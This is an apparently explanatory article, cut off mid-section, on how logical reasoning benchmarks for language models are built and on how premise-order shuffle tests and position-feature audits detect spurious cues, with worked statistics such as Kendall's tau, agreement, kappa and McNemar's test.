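# Premise-order shuffling and spurious cues in logical reasoning benchmarks

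## Premises, labels and spurious cues in reasoning benchmarks

Each item in a logical reasoning benchmark gives some premises and asks what follows from them. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well language models perform deduction. Because the order of the premises does not affect what follows from them, evaluators can reorder them, give the item to the model again and compare the two answers. If the answers differ, the order may have affected the model. Matching answers do not establish that the model used deduction, since it can also find right answers through regularities that survive any reordering.

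Take an item with three statements:

- If A then B.
- If B then C.
- A.

Suppose a benchmark item states that A is true, that if A then B, and that if B then C, and then asks whether C is true. The three statements are the premises, which the model must assume to be true. In program-generated benchmarks, a premise is usually either a fact, such as A, or an if-then rule. The query is the statement whose status the model must decide, here C. The label is the answer recorded as correct for the item, here True.

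Premises entail a statement when that statement is true in every case in which all the premises are true. Three letters, each true or false, give eight cases, and each premise rules some of them out.

| Premise | Cases it rules out |
|---|---|
| A | the four in which A is false |
| If A then B | the two in which A is true and B is false |
| If B then C | the two in which B is true and C is false |

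Only the case in which all three letters are true remains, so the premises entail C. Applying the premises in any order leaves the same case, so all six orderings of the three premises entail C. The same is true of longer items, because entailment relates a set of premises to a statement, and a set has no order.

A proof reaches its answer in steps. From A and "If A then B" one infers B, and from B and "If B then C" one infers C. Premises are in forward order when they appear in the order the proof uses them, which here is A, "If A then B", "If B then C". A premise the proof does not need, such as "If D then E", is a distractor. Distractors are common. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a dataset whose items have roughly fifteen to twenty sentences, of which typically only one to six are needed to prove a given query.

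### Two labels or three

Suppose the query in the small item is D instead of C. The premises neither prove nor refute D, and benchmarks label such cases differently. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement without a proof counts as false, so the label is False. The open-world assumption leaves its truth undetermined, so the label is Uncertain (Unknown or Neutral in some benchmarks). RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presented a successor to RuleTaker that has a version for each assumption.

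The open-world labels have exact conditions:

- True: the premises entail the query and do not entail its negation.
- False: the premises entail the negation and do not entail the query.
- Uncertain: the premises entail neither.

In the remaining case, the premises entail both a statement and its negation. This happens only when the premises contradict one another, and most benchmark builders exclude it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) kept it as a fourth label, Paradox, in *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, so that a model would have to look for proofs of both the statement and its negation.

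A small edit can change an item's label. In an example from *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is True. If the rule instead requires Charlie to be tall and round, the label becomes Unknown, because the premises don't establish whether he is round. A closed-world benchmark would label the statement False. The closed-world convention can produce odd conclusions when rules contain negations. Clark and colleagues give the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Given only this rule, a closed-world reasoner cannot prove that the car has gas, so it assumes the car has none and concludes that the car is not working.

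The label False can mean that a statement is refuted or only that it can't be proved. Under the closed-world convention, any feature that makes a proof more likely also predicts the label. The number of labels also affects how to interpret scores, because random guessing earns 50% with two evenly balanced labels and about 33% with three.

### Benchmarks from programs and from people

A generator is a program that produces the items of a synthetic benchmark. The RuleTaker generator works in four steps:

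1. It draws up to sixteen facts and nine rules at random, using small pools of names, attributes and relations.
2. A formal reasoner applies the rules until nothing new follows, and keeps the proofs.
3. The generator picks queries from the statements that the reasoner derived and from others that it did not. It negates some of them, so that True and False come out equally often.
4. Templates turn everything into English, for instance "If someone is young and round then they are kind."

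Tafjord and colleagues reused this design for ProofWriter, fixed some inconsistencies in how it handled negation, and stored every possible proof of each provable query, more than 3,000 for some queries.

Drawing benchmark items at random requires deciding what to draw first and how often. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) faced this decision in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* when they built SimpleLogic, a closed-world benchmark whose items contain 5 to 30 adjectives linked by up to 120 rules. They calculated that more than 99.99% of the items in a uniform sample would have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules, leaving almost no small problems to test. They therefore tried two other methods. The first draws the facts and rules and then computes the labels, while the second assigns the labels and then draws facts and rules that agree with them. Both methods label items correctly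 and can produce every item in the permitted space, but they produce the items with different frequencies.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduces PrOntoQA, which generates questions from a hierarchy of concepts, such as cats, carnivores and mammals. It usually replaces the real names with invented ones like "wumpus", so that a model cannot rely on knowledge about animals. The generator chooses a concept, places a named individual under it, and follows the hierarchy upward to build a proof. It then writes out the hierarchy as premises and asks about either the conclusion of the proof or its negation, with equal probability. Every query can therefore be proved or refuted, so two labels suffice without a closed-world assumption. A setting controls whether the premises list the hierarchy from the bottom up, in the order of the proof steps, or from the top down,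 in reverse.

Other benchmarks come from human writers. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) built *FOLIO* from 487 short stories, each a list of premises with one or more conclusions to judge True, False or Unknown. It has 1,435 conclusions, and every sentence has a parallel formula in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". ReClor and LogiQA have no such formulas and use multiple-choice questions about passages in ordinary prose. ReClor takes its reading comprehension questions from the GMAT and LSAT, two admission tests for graduate schools, and LogiQA draws on the Chinese civil service examination.

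Some projects mix the two approaches. Tian and colleagues had a program produce the logic and its first English wording, then had people correct the grammar and vary the phrasing. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to compose the argument and fill it with sentences from a database of more than a million general statements, such as "doors are solids". The sentences come from people, but the program combines them arbitrarily, and the label often contradicts real-world facts.

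### Where regularities get in

A spurious cue is a feature of an item that predicts its label in a given dataset, although the label does not follow logically from the feature. Items with the feature have a different mix of labels from the dataset as a whole. A shortcut rule is an explicit procedure that predicts labels from such cues without deduction. A high score for a shortcut rule shows that the dataset contains the cue, but not whether a particular model uses it.

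In synthetic benchmarks, cues tend to come from the sampling choices and the templates. Saparov and He describe an early version of PrOntoQA that had no distractors, on which InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, predicted the labels almost perfectly. If the query was "Sally is a vertebrate", the generator guaranteed that exactly one premise would mention vertebrates, in the form "Every … is a vertebrate" or "Every … is not a vertebrate". A model could answer by finding that premise and checking whether it contained "not", ignoring its subject and all the other premises. Saparov and He removed the cue by adding, at a random position, a distractor about an unconnected concept with the opposite property ("Every insect is not a vertebrate"). Shuffling the premises would not have exposed the problem, since the premise that gives away the answer is just as easy to find in any position.

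Sampling choices can also leave gaps in generated data, which carry over to models trained on it. Clark and colleagues tested their models on hand-written rules about an electrical circuit. In the most complex version, a model whose training covered only one-step inferences scored 97.5%, while the model with the deepest training scored 76.7%. Nearly all the failures at greater depths involved a kind of query that the generator had very rarely produced, which Clark and colleagues describe as a possible "blind spot".

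Human-written questions have different problems, because people have habits of phrasing and know things about the world. Chen and colleagues point to a FOLIO question on whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which a well-informed reader can answer without any premises. They suspect that writers unintentionally tend to make the right answer agree with reality. This is plausible, since GPT-4 correctly answered 52.1% of the four-option questions in LogiQA 2.0 with the premises withheld. Knowledge also makes low scores harder to interpret. Tian and colleagues argue that a poor result on ReClor or LogiQA does not establish a lack of logical ability, because the model may have lacked the common sense or specialist knowledge that the questions also require.

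### Why correct labels are not enough

Worry about cues became prominent in 2018, in work on natural language inference. A dataset for this task pairs a premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained models on the hypotheses alone. The models could often predict the label, which should have been nearly impossible without the premise. Kaushik and Lipton reported similar results for reading comprehension in the same year. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) review this work in *Data and its (dis)contents* and trace many such problems to assumptions in the design of the tasks and to vague instructions for the people who supplied the labels. For example, a worker who has to write a contradiction may just add "not". The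 findings made evaluators suspicious of high scores in general. If a model does well with half of the item missing, its score on complete items is poor evidence that it has compared the two halves. Tests that withhold part of the item are called partial-input tests.

Synthetic logic datasets seemed less prone to spurious cues because a reasoner computes the labels, which keeps annotators' habits out of them, and the statements are arbitrary enough that general knowledge is of little use. RuleTaker also had balanced labels. Clark and colleagues trained a simpler network, the decomposable attention model, on their data as a check. It scored between 57.8% and 72.5% on test sets matching its training data, where guessing would earn 50%. They took this as a sign that the datasets were not trivially solvable, which seems fair. Some of the surplus over 50% may even be legitimate, since the easiest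 queries only require looking up a stated fact. But one weak model's limited success does not rule out spurious cues in the data.

A solver checks each item separately, so it can't detect a cue that appears only across the whole dataset. For example, a generator could make its True items by asking about the last letter in a chain of rules, and its Uncertain items by asking about a letter that appears nowhere in the premises. A solver would confirm every label, but one could also label the entire dataset correctly by checking whether the letter appears, without following any rules. JustLogic had a milder version of this problem. Chen and colleagues found that its labels matched complete truth tables on 6,972 of 7,000 items (99.60%), yet a shortcut rule with access to the generator's own symbols reached 79.6% on the test set.

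Benchmark builders know about spurious cues and take precautions against them. Tian and colleagues used different names and adjectives for training and testing, and Sanyal and colleagues balanced the labels within each set of premises as well as across the dataset. These measures counter the cues their designers had in mind, but others can remain. Zhang and colleagues argue that some are inherent in logical problems. In SimpleLogic, for example, the number of rules alone predicts the label better than guessing.

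A generator or writer must also choose the order of the premises. If True items tended to list their premises in forward order and other items did not, the order could help a model predict the label. This would be an order cue, a spurious cue in the arrangement of the premises that random shuffling removes. The cue in the early PrOntoQA and the number of rules in SimpleLogic are not order cues, because shuffling leaves both unchanged. A high score on a logic benchmark therefore raises the questions of whether the order of the premises helps models score and whether anything else in the benchmark's construction does.

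## How a premise-shuffling test is built and scored

Evaluators measure the effect of premise order with a shuffle test. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, describe the shuffling itself formally: they apply a random permutation to an item's premises, keep the conclusion and label, and make one or more shuffled copies of each item. Their main aim was to produce extra training data, but they also made shuffled test sets this way. A test has six steps:

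1. Split the item into premises, and set aside the instructions and the query.
2. Check that every premise keeps its meaning wherever it stands.
3. Draw one or more new orders.
4. Reassemble the item in each new order, with the same query and label.
5. Give the model the original and shuffled versions in separate requests, with the same instructions and decoding settings.
6. Mark the answers and compare them item by item.

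Decoding settings determine how a model chooses each word from its predicted probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding for every order they tested. For JustLogic, Chen and colleagues used sampling, which adds noise to any comparison of two runs.

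Every logic problem in the study by Chen, Chi and colleagues has the label True, so a model could score 100% by always answering True. They therefore mark an answer correct only if it gives a complete, valid proof with no invented facts or rules. Most benchmarks check only the label, so a lucky guess gets full credit whether or not the premises are shuffled.

### When premises can be moved

Rules such as "If A then B" mean the same thing anywhere in a list, but a sentence in ordinary prose may depend on the one before it. In "Erin is tall. She is kind if Charlie is round", swapping the sentences leaves "she" without a clear referent. An evaluator can replace "she" with "Erin", but should do so in both the original and shuffled versions so that they differ only in order.

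Whether a pronoun causes trouble depends on where the evaluator splits the text. CLUTRR, a benchmark about family relationships, contains the sentence "Clarence took his granddaughter Lorraine to the movies and they enjoyed themselves." The evaluator can move the whole sentence safely because its pronouns refer to people named within it. If the evaluator splits it at "and", the reader needs the first half to know who "they" are in the second.

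Numbered premises cause a similar problem when the query or another premise refers to "statement 2". The evaluator can renumber the list and update every reference, or keep each number with its sentence, which shows the old order. Excluding such items may be simpler. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) had the same problem in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* when they shuffled sets of images for models that read both text and pictures. In one dataset, 52 of 70 items referred to an image by its position, and they excluded those items from their main results.

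The order of sentences in a story often shows the order of events. Chen, Chi and colleagues reordered grade-school maths problems to make a dataset called R-GSM, excluding problems for which no other order preserved the answer. In one problem they kept, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses ten bills "while getting home". He then spends half of what remains, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last, but the phrase "while getting home" still shows when he lost them, so the answer is still 240 bills. Without that phrase, a reader could reasonably subtract the ten bills at the end and get 290.

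The order of other parts of the item may also be informative. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses generated puzzles that list people's names and then state who stands in front of whom. An earlier version of the generator listed the names in the order the people stood, which gave away the answer. Shuffling only the premises would not have removed this cue.

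### Choosing the new orders

A random shuffle can return the original order. This happens one time in six with three premises and one time in 120 with five, so tests on short items need a check for repeats. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, presents each question's answer options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders, and checks for duplicates among the random ones. All models receive the same orders for a given question, so differences between models cannot come from one getting easier orders.

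Evaluators can also search for orders that cause failures. For R-GSM, Chen, Chi and colleagues used a program to try alternative orders until one made a model fail, then based their rewritten problem on that order if it left the answer unchanged. This search finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting drop in accuracy probably overstates the average effect of a random shuffle.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to control how far the new order departs from the forward order. Chen, Chi and colleagues do this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Number the *n* premises by their place in the forward order. A pair is an inversion if the premise with the higher number comes first in the text. If *I* is the number of inversions, then

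τ = 1 − 4*I* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so τ equals the share of pairs in forward order minus the share in reverse order. Suppose an item lists four rules as 2, 1, 4, 3. Two of its six pairs are in reverse order (2 and 1, 4 and 3), so *I* = 2 and τ = 1 − 8/12 = 1/3.

| Order of the four rules | Inversions | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (forward) | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
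| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (backward) | 6 | −1 |

In forward order, a reader can apply each rule as they reach it. Backward order starts with the rule that yields the conclusion, which suits a reader who works from the query back to the facts. Intermediate values of τ are harder to interpret because quite different rearrangements can have the same value. For example, the orders 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 4 have the same τ, but the first swaps two pairs of neighbours and the second moves a single rule two places earlier.

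A random order inverts half the pairs on average, so the average τ is 0, but individual shuffles of short lists can be far from 0. Of the 24 possible orders of four rules, only six have τ = 0, and nine have τ of at least 1/3, including the forward order. The standard deviation of τ across random orders is about 0.49 for four rules and 0.22 for twelve. Chen, Chi and colleagues avoid this variation by choosing orders with τ at or near 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, while He and colleagues sort their shuffled orders into bands of τ.

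An item may have several forward orders if its query has several proofs, and an Uncertain item has none because it has no proof. τ describes only the premises that the proof uses, because distractors have no place in it. For an Uncertain item, the evaluator can still measure the distance between the shuffled order and the published one, but that is a different quantity.

Computing τ for the published order is also useful, because the generator may have already randomised the premises. In that case, a shuffle test compares one random order with another, and accuracy may hardly change even if the model would do much better with the premises in forward order.

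### Counting the items that change

The most common score is the accuracy difference, the accuracy on the shuffled items minus the accuracy on the originals. It is easy to read, but it does not show how many individual answers changed. Jiang and Zhai divide the pairs of answers into three shares:

- *R*: both answers are correct.
- *D*: both answers are wrong.
- *U*: exactly one answer is correct.

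Every pair belongs to one of these groups, so *R* + *D* + *U* = 1. The pairs in *U* are the flips, which each have one correct answer out of two, so the mean accuracy over both versions is *R* + *U*/2.

With two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same, so the model gives both versions the same answer on a share *R* + *D* of the items. With three labels, a model could wrongly answer False to one version and Uncertain to the other, so agreement is at most *R* + *D*, as Jiang and Zhai point out.

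A model's accuracy on the original and shuffled versions does not determine the share of items it answers correctly in both (*R*), incorrectly in both (*D*), or correctly in only one (*U*). Suppose a model scores 70% on each version. It may have answered the same items correctly both times, giving *R* = 70%, *D* = 30% and *U* = 0. Or its errors may not overlap, giving *R* = 40%, *D* = 0 and *U* = 60%. Jiang and Zhai prove that any value of *R* between 40% and 70% is possible. In one of their comparisons, which involved rewording as well as shuffling, GPT-5-mini's accuracy differed by only two points between versions, yet it answered only one version correctly in about a third of the pairs.

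High agreement can be just as misleading. A model that answers "yes" to everything agrees with itself perfectly. Jiang and Zhai therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent answers with the same overall rate of "yes". If that rate is *q*, the expected agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Their corrected score is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

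Two models that each give the same answer across premise orders on 85% of items can have different κ values. If one answers "yes" half the time, its expected agreement is 50% and its κ is 0.70. If the other answers "yes" 90% of the time, its expected agreement is 82% and its κ is only about 0.17. κ corrects for a tendency to favor one answer, but it does not measure correctness, so *R* is still needed.

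Scoring also needs a rule for answers that the evaluator cannot read. In the experiments by Jiang and Zhai, Gemma-4-31B often reached its 20-token limit before answering. The choice of rule changed its average agreement by almost 19 points, from 91.6% over pairs with two readable answers to 72.9% when an unreadable answer counted as a disagreement.

Studies define "flip" differently. For *U*, Jiang and Zhai count a flip only when the answer changes between correct and wrong. Paruchuri and colleagues count any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another, so their flip rates are not directly comparable with *U*.

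### Testing the accuracy difference

Let *b* be the number of items the model gets right only in the original order, and *c* the number it gets right only when the premises are shuffled. With *N* items, the loss of accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. Items in *R* and *D* contribute nothing to this loss. Even a model unaffected by order may score slightly differently on two runs, so McNemar's test is used to assess whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain.

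If neither version is easier, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often *b* + *c* tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When there are enough flips, evaluators can use the approximation

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

By convention, a value of *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With few flips, the exact binomial calculation is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes an example comparing two methods on 20 items, in which one method fixes eight errors and introduces one. In nine fair coin tosses, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, has a probability of 20/512, or about 3.9%.

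The statistical test is two-sided because shuffling can help as well as hurt. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), for instance, random order improved performance on the problems from one generator.

Both versions of the test contain the same easy and hard problems, so their accuracies tend to rise and fall together and shouldn't be treated as scores on separate sets of items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where accuracy is 50% and answers flip between right and wrong on 10% of items. Ignoring the pairing in that case would overstate the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, enough to hide many real effects.

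For a larger example, suppose two models, X and Y, each take a 1,050-item benchmark. Both get 630 items right in the original order and 595 when the premises are shuffled, a net loss of 35 items, or 3.3 percentage points. The benchmark size and net loss match a result Chen and colleagues reported for one model on JustLogic, but the flip counts are hypothetical.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
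| Correct in both orders (*R*) | 530 (50.5%) | 380 (36.2%) |
| Wrong in both orders (*D*) | 355 (33.8%) | 205 (19.5%) |
| Correct only in the original order (*b*) | 100 | 250 |
| Correct only when shuffled (*c*) | 65 | 215 |
| All flips (*U*) | 165 (15.7%) | 465 (44.3%) |
| Accuracy difference | −3.3 points | −3.3 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −5.7 to −0.9 | −7.4 to +0.7 |
| *z* | 2.7 | 1.6 |

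The drop is significant for Model X (*z* = 35/√165, or about 2.7) but not for Model Y (*z* = 35/√465, or about 1.6). Both models fell by 3.3 points, so someone who sees only that figure cannot tell which drop is significant. Kübler and colleagues show more generally that a given accuracy difference becomes harder to detect as the number of flips grows.

Model Y has the less significant result, even though its answers switched between right and wrong on nearly three times as many items, because McNemar's test tests for a net gain or loss. If 200 items flipped each way, *z* would be exactly 0, however strongly the order affected each answer. A non-significant result also does not establish that accuracy stayed the same, since Model Y's interval includes a loss of more than seven points. A useful report therefore gives *b* and *c*, or at least *R*, *D* and *U*, alongside the accuracy difference.

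Studies that test many models also need to correct for false positives. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 84%. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice evaluation, makes 36 comparisons per benchmark and applies Holm's correction. The correction compares the smallest *p*-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

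### Separating order from noise and wording

Flips can occur without any change in the prompt. If a model answers an item correctly with probability *p* each time, the item will flip between two independent runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). An item that the model gets right nine times in ten therefore flips in 18% of pairs of runs. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but small numerical errors can still change the output. Kübler and colleagues reran the same command at temperature zero, the usual setting for greedy decoding, and 1.3% of items flipped.

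Rerunning the unshuffled items measures how many answers flip from sampling noise alone. If Model Y produces about 450 flips when given the same prompts twice, its 465 flips under shuffling could be almost entirely noise. If the rerun produces only 30, the new order must have affected many answers, even though the accuracy difference was not significant. Sampling noise does not by itself favour either version, so McNemar's test remains valid, but the extra flips make a real loss of accuracy harder to detect.

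Paruchuri and colleagues score this comparison by running each item in six different orders, running one fixed order six times, and subtracting the second rate of changed answers from the first. The difference estimates how much order adds to the noise. It cannot identify which changes order caused, and it can be negative when noise dominates. Jiang and Zhai, who resend only their original prompts, caution that a model may be less certain about one version than the other. Rerunning both versions would address this.

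The shuffled and repeated conditions must use the same number of runs per item. Paruchuri and colleagues count an item as changed if any of its six answers differs from the others, so adding more orders can only raise the rate of changed items. If a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no item 90% of the time, regardless of order, at least one answer will differ in 18% of pairs of runs but in 47% of sets of six. Comparing six shuffled runs with two repeated runs would make this noise look like order sensitivity.

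Testing several permutations of each item also shows how much the result depends on the particular order drawn. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) uses this approach to check whether models had memorised the original order of answer labels in image-location tasks. It compares accuracy in the original order with the mean over three random orders, then compares that difference with the spread among the random orders. For the open-weight models, the difference was within that spread.

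Six shuffled copies of an item are not independent, because if an item is hard, all its copies are likely to be hard. Treating 1,050 items in six orders as 6,300 separate observations would make the result look too precise. Jiang and Zhai avoid this by keeping all versions of an item together when they use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

The test has to keep reordering separate from rewording. Some tests of logical robustness deliberately reword the premises. Sanyal and colleagues, for example, replace "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall" with "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". The two rules are logically equivalent, but the second contains two negations, so a wrong answer may reflect trouble with negation. R-GSM also mixes reordering with some rewording, because it allows minor edits to keep the reordered problems grammatical.

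Jiang and Zhai separate the effects of order and wording by changing only the order, only the wording, or both, and by resending the identical prompt. GPT-4.1's answers matched its original ones on 96.4% of items when the prompt was identical, 92.6% after reshuffling, 80.2% after rewording every premise, and 79.7% after both. A researcher who ran only the combined version would have seen a large drop in agreement and could easily have attributed it to premise order, when most of it came from the wording.

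## Three ways a model can depend on premise order

Suppose an evaluator changes only the order of the premises, and a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Three different situations could produce this drop:

- The order is an order cue, so a model can guess the label from the arrangement.
- The order follows the same pattern in every item, whatever the label. It gives no hint of the answer, but it allows an easier procedure, such as always combining the next premise with the result just before it.
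- The published order follows no pattern, but the model handles some orders worse than others, and the evaluator's orders happen to be harder ones.

An order cue is a fault in the benchmark because it lets a model get credit for guessing. When the premises follow a regular order, the model may actually work out the answers, but perhaps only in that order. In the third case, the benchmark is sound and the weakness is in the model.

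### An order that predicts the label

A hypothetical closed-world benchmark has equal numbers of True and False items. Each item lists some facts and then ten rules, only one of which has the query as its conclusion. An item is True if the other premises establish that rule's condition, and False otherwise. The benchmark's generator puts this rule last in 80% of True items and 30% of False items.

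A model can answer True if the last rule concludes the query and False otherwise, without checking whether any rule applies. This shortcut gets 80% of True items and 70% of False items right, or 75% overall. A uniform shuffle puts the rule that concludes the query last in 10% of items with either label, so the shortcut gets 10% of True items and 90% of False items right, or 50% overall.

A model could mix this guess with real deduction. If it deduces the answer to 60% of items and guesses the rest from position, it scores 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 90%. After shuffling it scores 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80%, the drop described above. Its new errors would fall almost entirely on True items, so it helps to check accuracy separately for each label. A loss concentrated on True items suggests an order cue, although a model that answers False whenever its deduction fails would produce the same pattern.

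The strength of the cue can also be expressed in bits. With balanced labels, a reader who knows nothing about an item lacks 1 bit of information about its label. Let H(*p*) be the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The concluding rule comes last in 55% of all items, so its position supplies

H(0.55) − ½H(0.8) − ½H(0.3) ≈ 0.993 − 0.361 − 0.441 ≈ 0.19 bits.

After a uniform shuffle, the position supplies 0 bits.

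### Information that a limited reader can use

An order cue is information about the label that the order of the premises adds to the premises themselves. This definition has a problem if taken literally, because the premises and the query already determine the label, so a reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing more about it from the order. By the standard measure, the cue in the toy benchmark would contain zero information once the reader knew the premises.

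The definition therefore needs to assume a reader with limited abilities. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measures how much of the information in an input a given family of models can use. It gives the example of an encrypted text, which contains as much information as the original, although an ordinary language model can use hardly any of it.

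Let V be the chosen family of models, X the input and Y the label. Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that a model in V can reach without seeing the input. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest value it can reach with the input. The V-usable information is the difference:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

To estimate it, one trains two models from the family, one on the real inputs and one on empty inputs, and compares the probabilities they give to the correct labels of held-out items. The comparison also works for a single item. In the toy benchmark, a model that sees only whether the concluding rule comes last gives these results:

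| Item | Share of items | Probability given to the correct label | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, rule last | 40% | 73% | +0.54 bits |
| True, rule elsewhere | 10% | 22% | −1.17 bits |
| False, rule last | 15% | 27% | −0.87 bits |
| False, rule elsewhere | 35% | 78% | +0.64 bits |

The weighted average is again 0.19 bits. The negative values belong to items on which the position misleads the model.

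To match the definition of an order cue, the measure must also take the premises as given. *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies a version for this purpose. If B stands for what the model already knows about the set of premises, such as their number, then the order adds

Iᵥ(order → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B and order).

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this version to a hate-speech dataset to test whether 50 offensive words predicted the label only because they reflected a post's general sentiment. The words supplied 0.490 bits on their own and 0.482 bits beyond what sentiment supplied, so sentiment explained almost none of their predictive value.

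To isolate an order cue, V should contain only models too weak to chain rules together. If V included a large language model, that model might reach the right answer more often when the premises come in a convenient order, and the measure would then be positive even if the order favoured neither label.

### Testing for an order cue directly

In practice, this means training a small classifier on position features alone:

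1. For each item, record features such as the position of the rule that concludes the query and the positions of the facts.
2. Train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression or a shallow decision tree, to predict the label from these features.
3. Measure its accuracy on held-out items.
4. Train and test the same kind of classifier on shuffled copies.
5. Compare the two accuracies.

The shuffled copies are needed because positions can reveal more than the order of the premises. For example, if a rule is 18th, the item has at least 18 premises, and in SimpleLogic the number of rules alone helps predict the label. A classifier could use this information in any order, so only the amount by which it does better on the original items than on the shuffled copies counts as evidence of an order cue.

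The features must also be defined for every item. Kendall's tau, for example, is undefined for Uncertain items, so a missing value would reveal the label.

With 1,000 held-out items and balanced labels, a classifier that guesses at random would usually score within about three points of 50%, so a cue that raised accuracy by 25 points would be obvious. If the classifier finds no cue, one may still exist, because the classifier can only detect patterns in the features it receives.

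*Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses small classifiers with six surface features to find other kinds of cue in benchmarks of truthfulness and other tasks. It reports AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two classes. The AUC was 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the AUC was 0.821 with all six features but 0.710 with word count alone. A position audit should likewise include several features, since the most obvious one may miss much of the cue.

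It also helps to compare a trained model with an explicit shortcut rule, as Bourigault (2026) did in *LeanPolish* using data from a program that shortens proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The program tries commands from a fixed menu, stops at the first one that works, and records that command and the failures before it as a group. A model trained to pick the working command was right on all 718 held-out groups, and so was a rule that ignored the mathematics and picked whichever command came latest in the menu.

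Bourigault then had the program try the whole menu and changed the task to picking the shortest acceptable command. The menu rule now scored 0%, while a newly trained model scored 70.1%. A model trained on the same task without the mathematical goal in its input scored 51.0%, so the goal provided useful information.

The original cue came from the order of the search, but shuffling the candidates would not have removed it. The menu never changed, so a command's name alone revealed its place. By the definition used here, this isn't an order cue.

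### Training and testing in both orders

A shuffle test usually changes only the test items. If evaluators can train the model themselves, they can also shuffle the training items, which gives four combinations. For a classifier that uses only the cue in the toy benchmark, the expected scores are:

| | Original test items | Shuffled test items |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original items | 75% | 50% |
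| Trained on shuffled items | 50% | 50% |

The first row is an ordinary shuffle test on a trained model. The second row shows the performance of a model that could not have learned the cue. A language model that can do some deduction would score higher in all four cells, but its score should still drop in the first row if it has learned to rely on position.

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) created an extreme position cue in SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a stretch of text from a passage. They trained BERT, a 2018 Google language model, only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 85.8 on test questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.1 on the others.

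A model trained on passages with the answers in a fixed position scored 37.5 overall, against 85.1 for a model trained on an equally large random sample. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the biased training passages, the overall score on the unshuffled test set rose to 81.9. The questions and answers were the same, so the fixed position of the answers had caused most of the drop.

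A full comparison also shows how much order helps a model that can learn to do without it. Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison on SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, by shuffling the individual words and training a new BERT model on the shuffled text. Usable information fell only from 1.19 to 1.13 bits per item for entailment, and by 0.08 or 0.09 bits for the other two labels, so BERT could get most of it from the words without their order. This does not show how well the model trained on normal sentences would have handled shuffled ones, which is a separate cell of the table.

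The four scores cannot distinguish an order cue from a regular order. A model that uses an order cue will do well on the original test and badly on the shuffled one, but so will a model that has learned a procedure for premises in forward order. The position classifier can distinguish them, because it beats its shuffled baseline only if premise order is correlated with the label.

If the published order is already random, all four scores should agree apart from noise. The evaluator then has to group the results by order, for instance by tau, to find out whether some orders are difficult for the model.

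### Models that never trained on the benchmark

Most shuffle tests use general-purpose models that the evaluator has not trained on the benchmark. Such a model could still benefit in three ways from the tendency of the concluding rule to come last in True items.

The prompt may contain examples from the benchmark, but a few examples convey a weak pattern unreliably. With two True and two False examples from the toy benchmark, the chance that all four fit the pattern is 0.8² × 0.7², or about 31%, so most prompts would contain at least one example that contradicts it.

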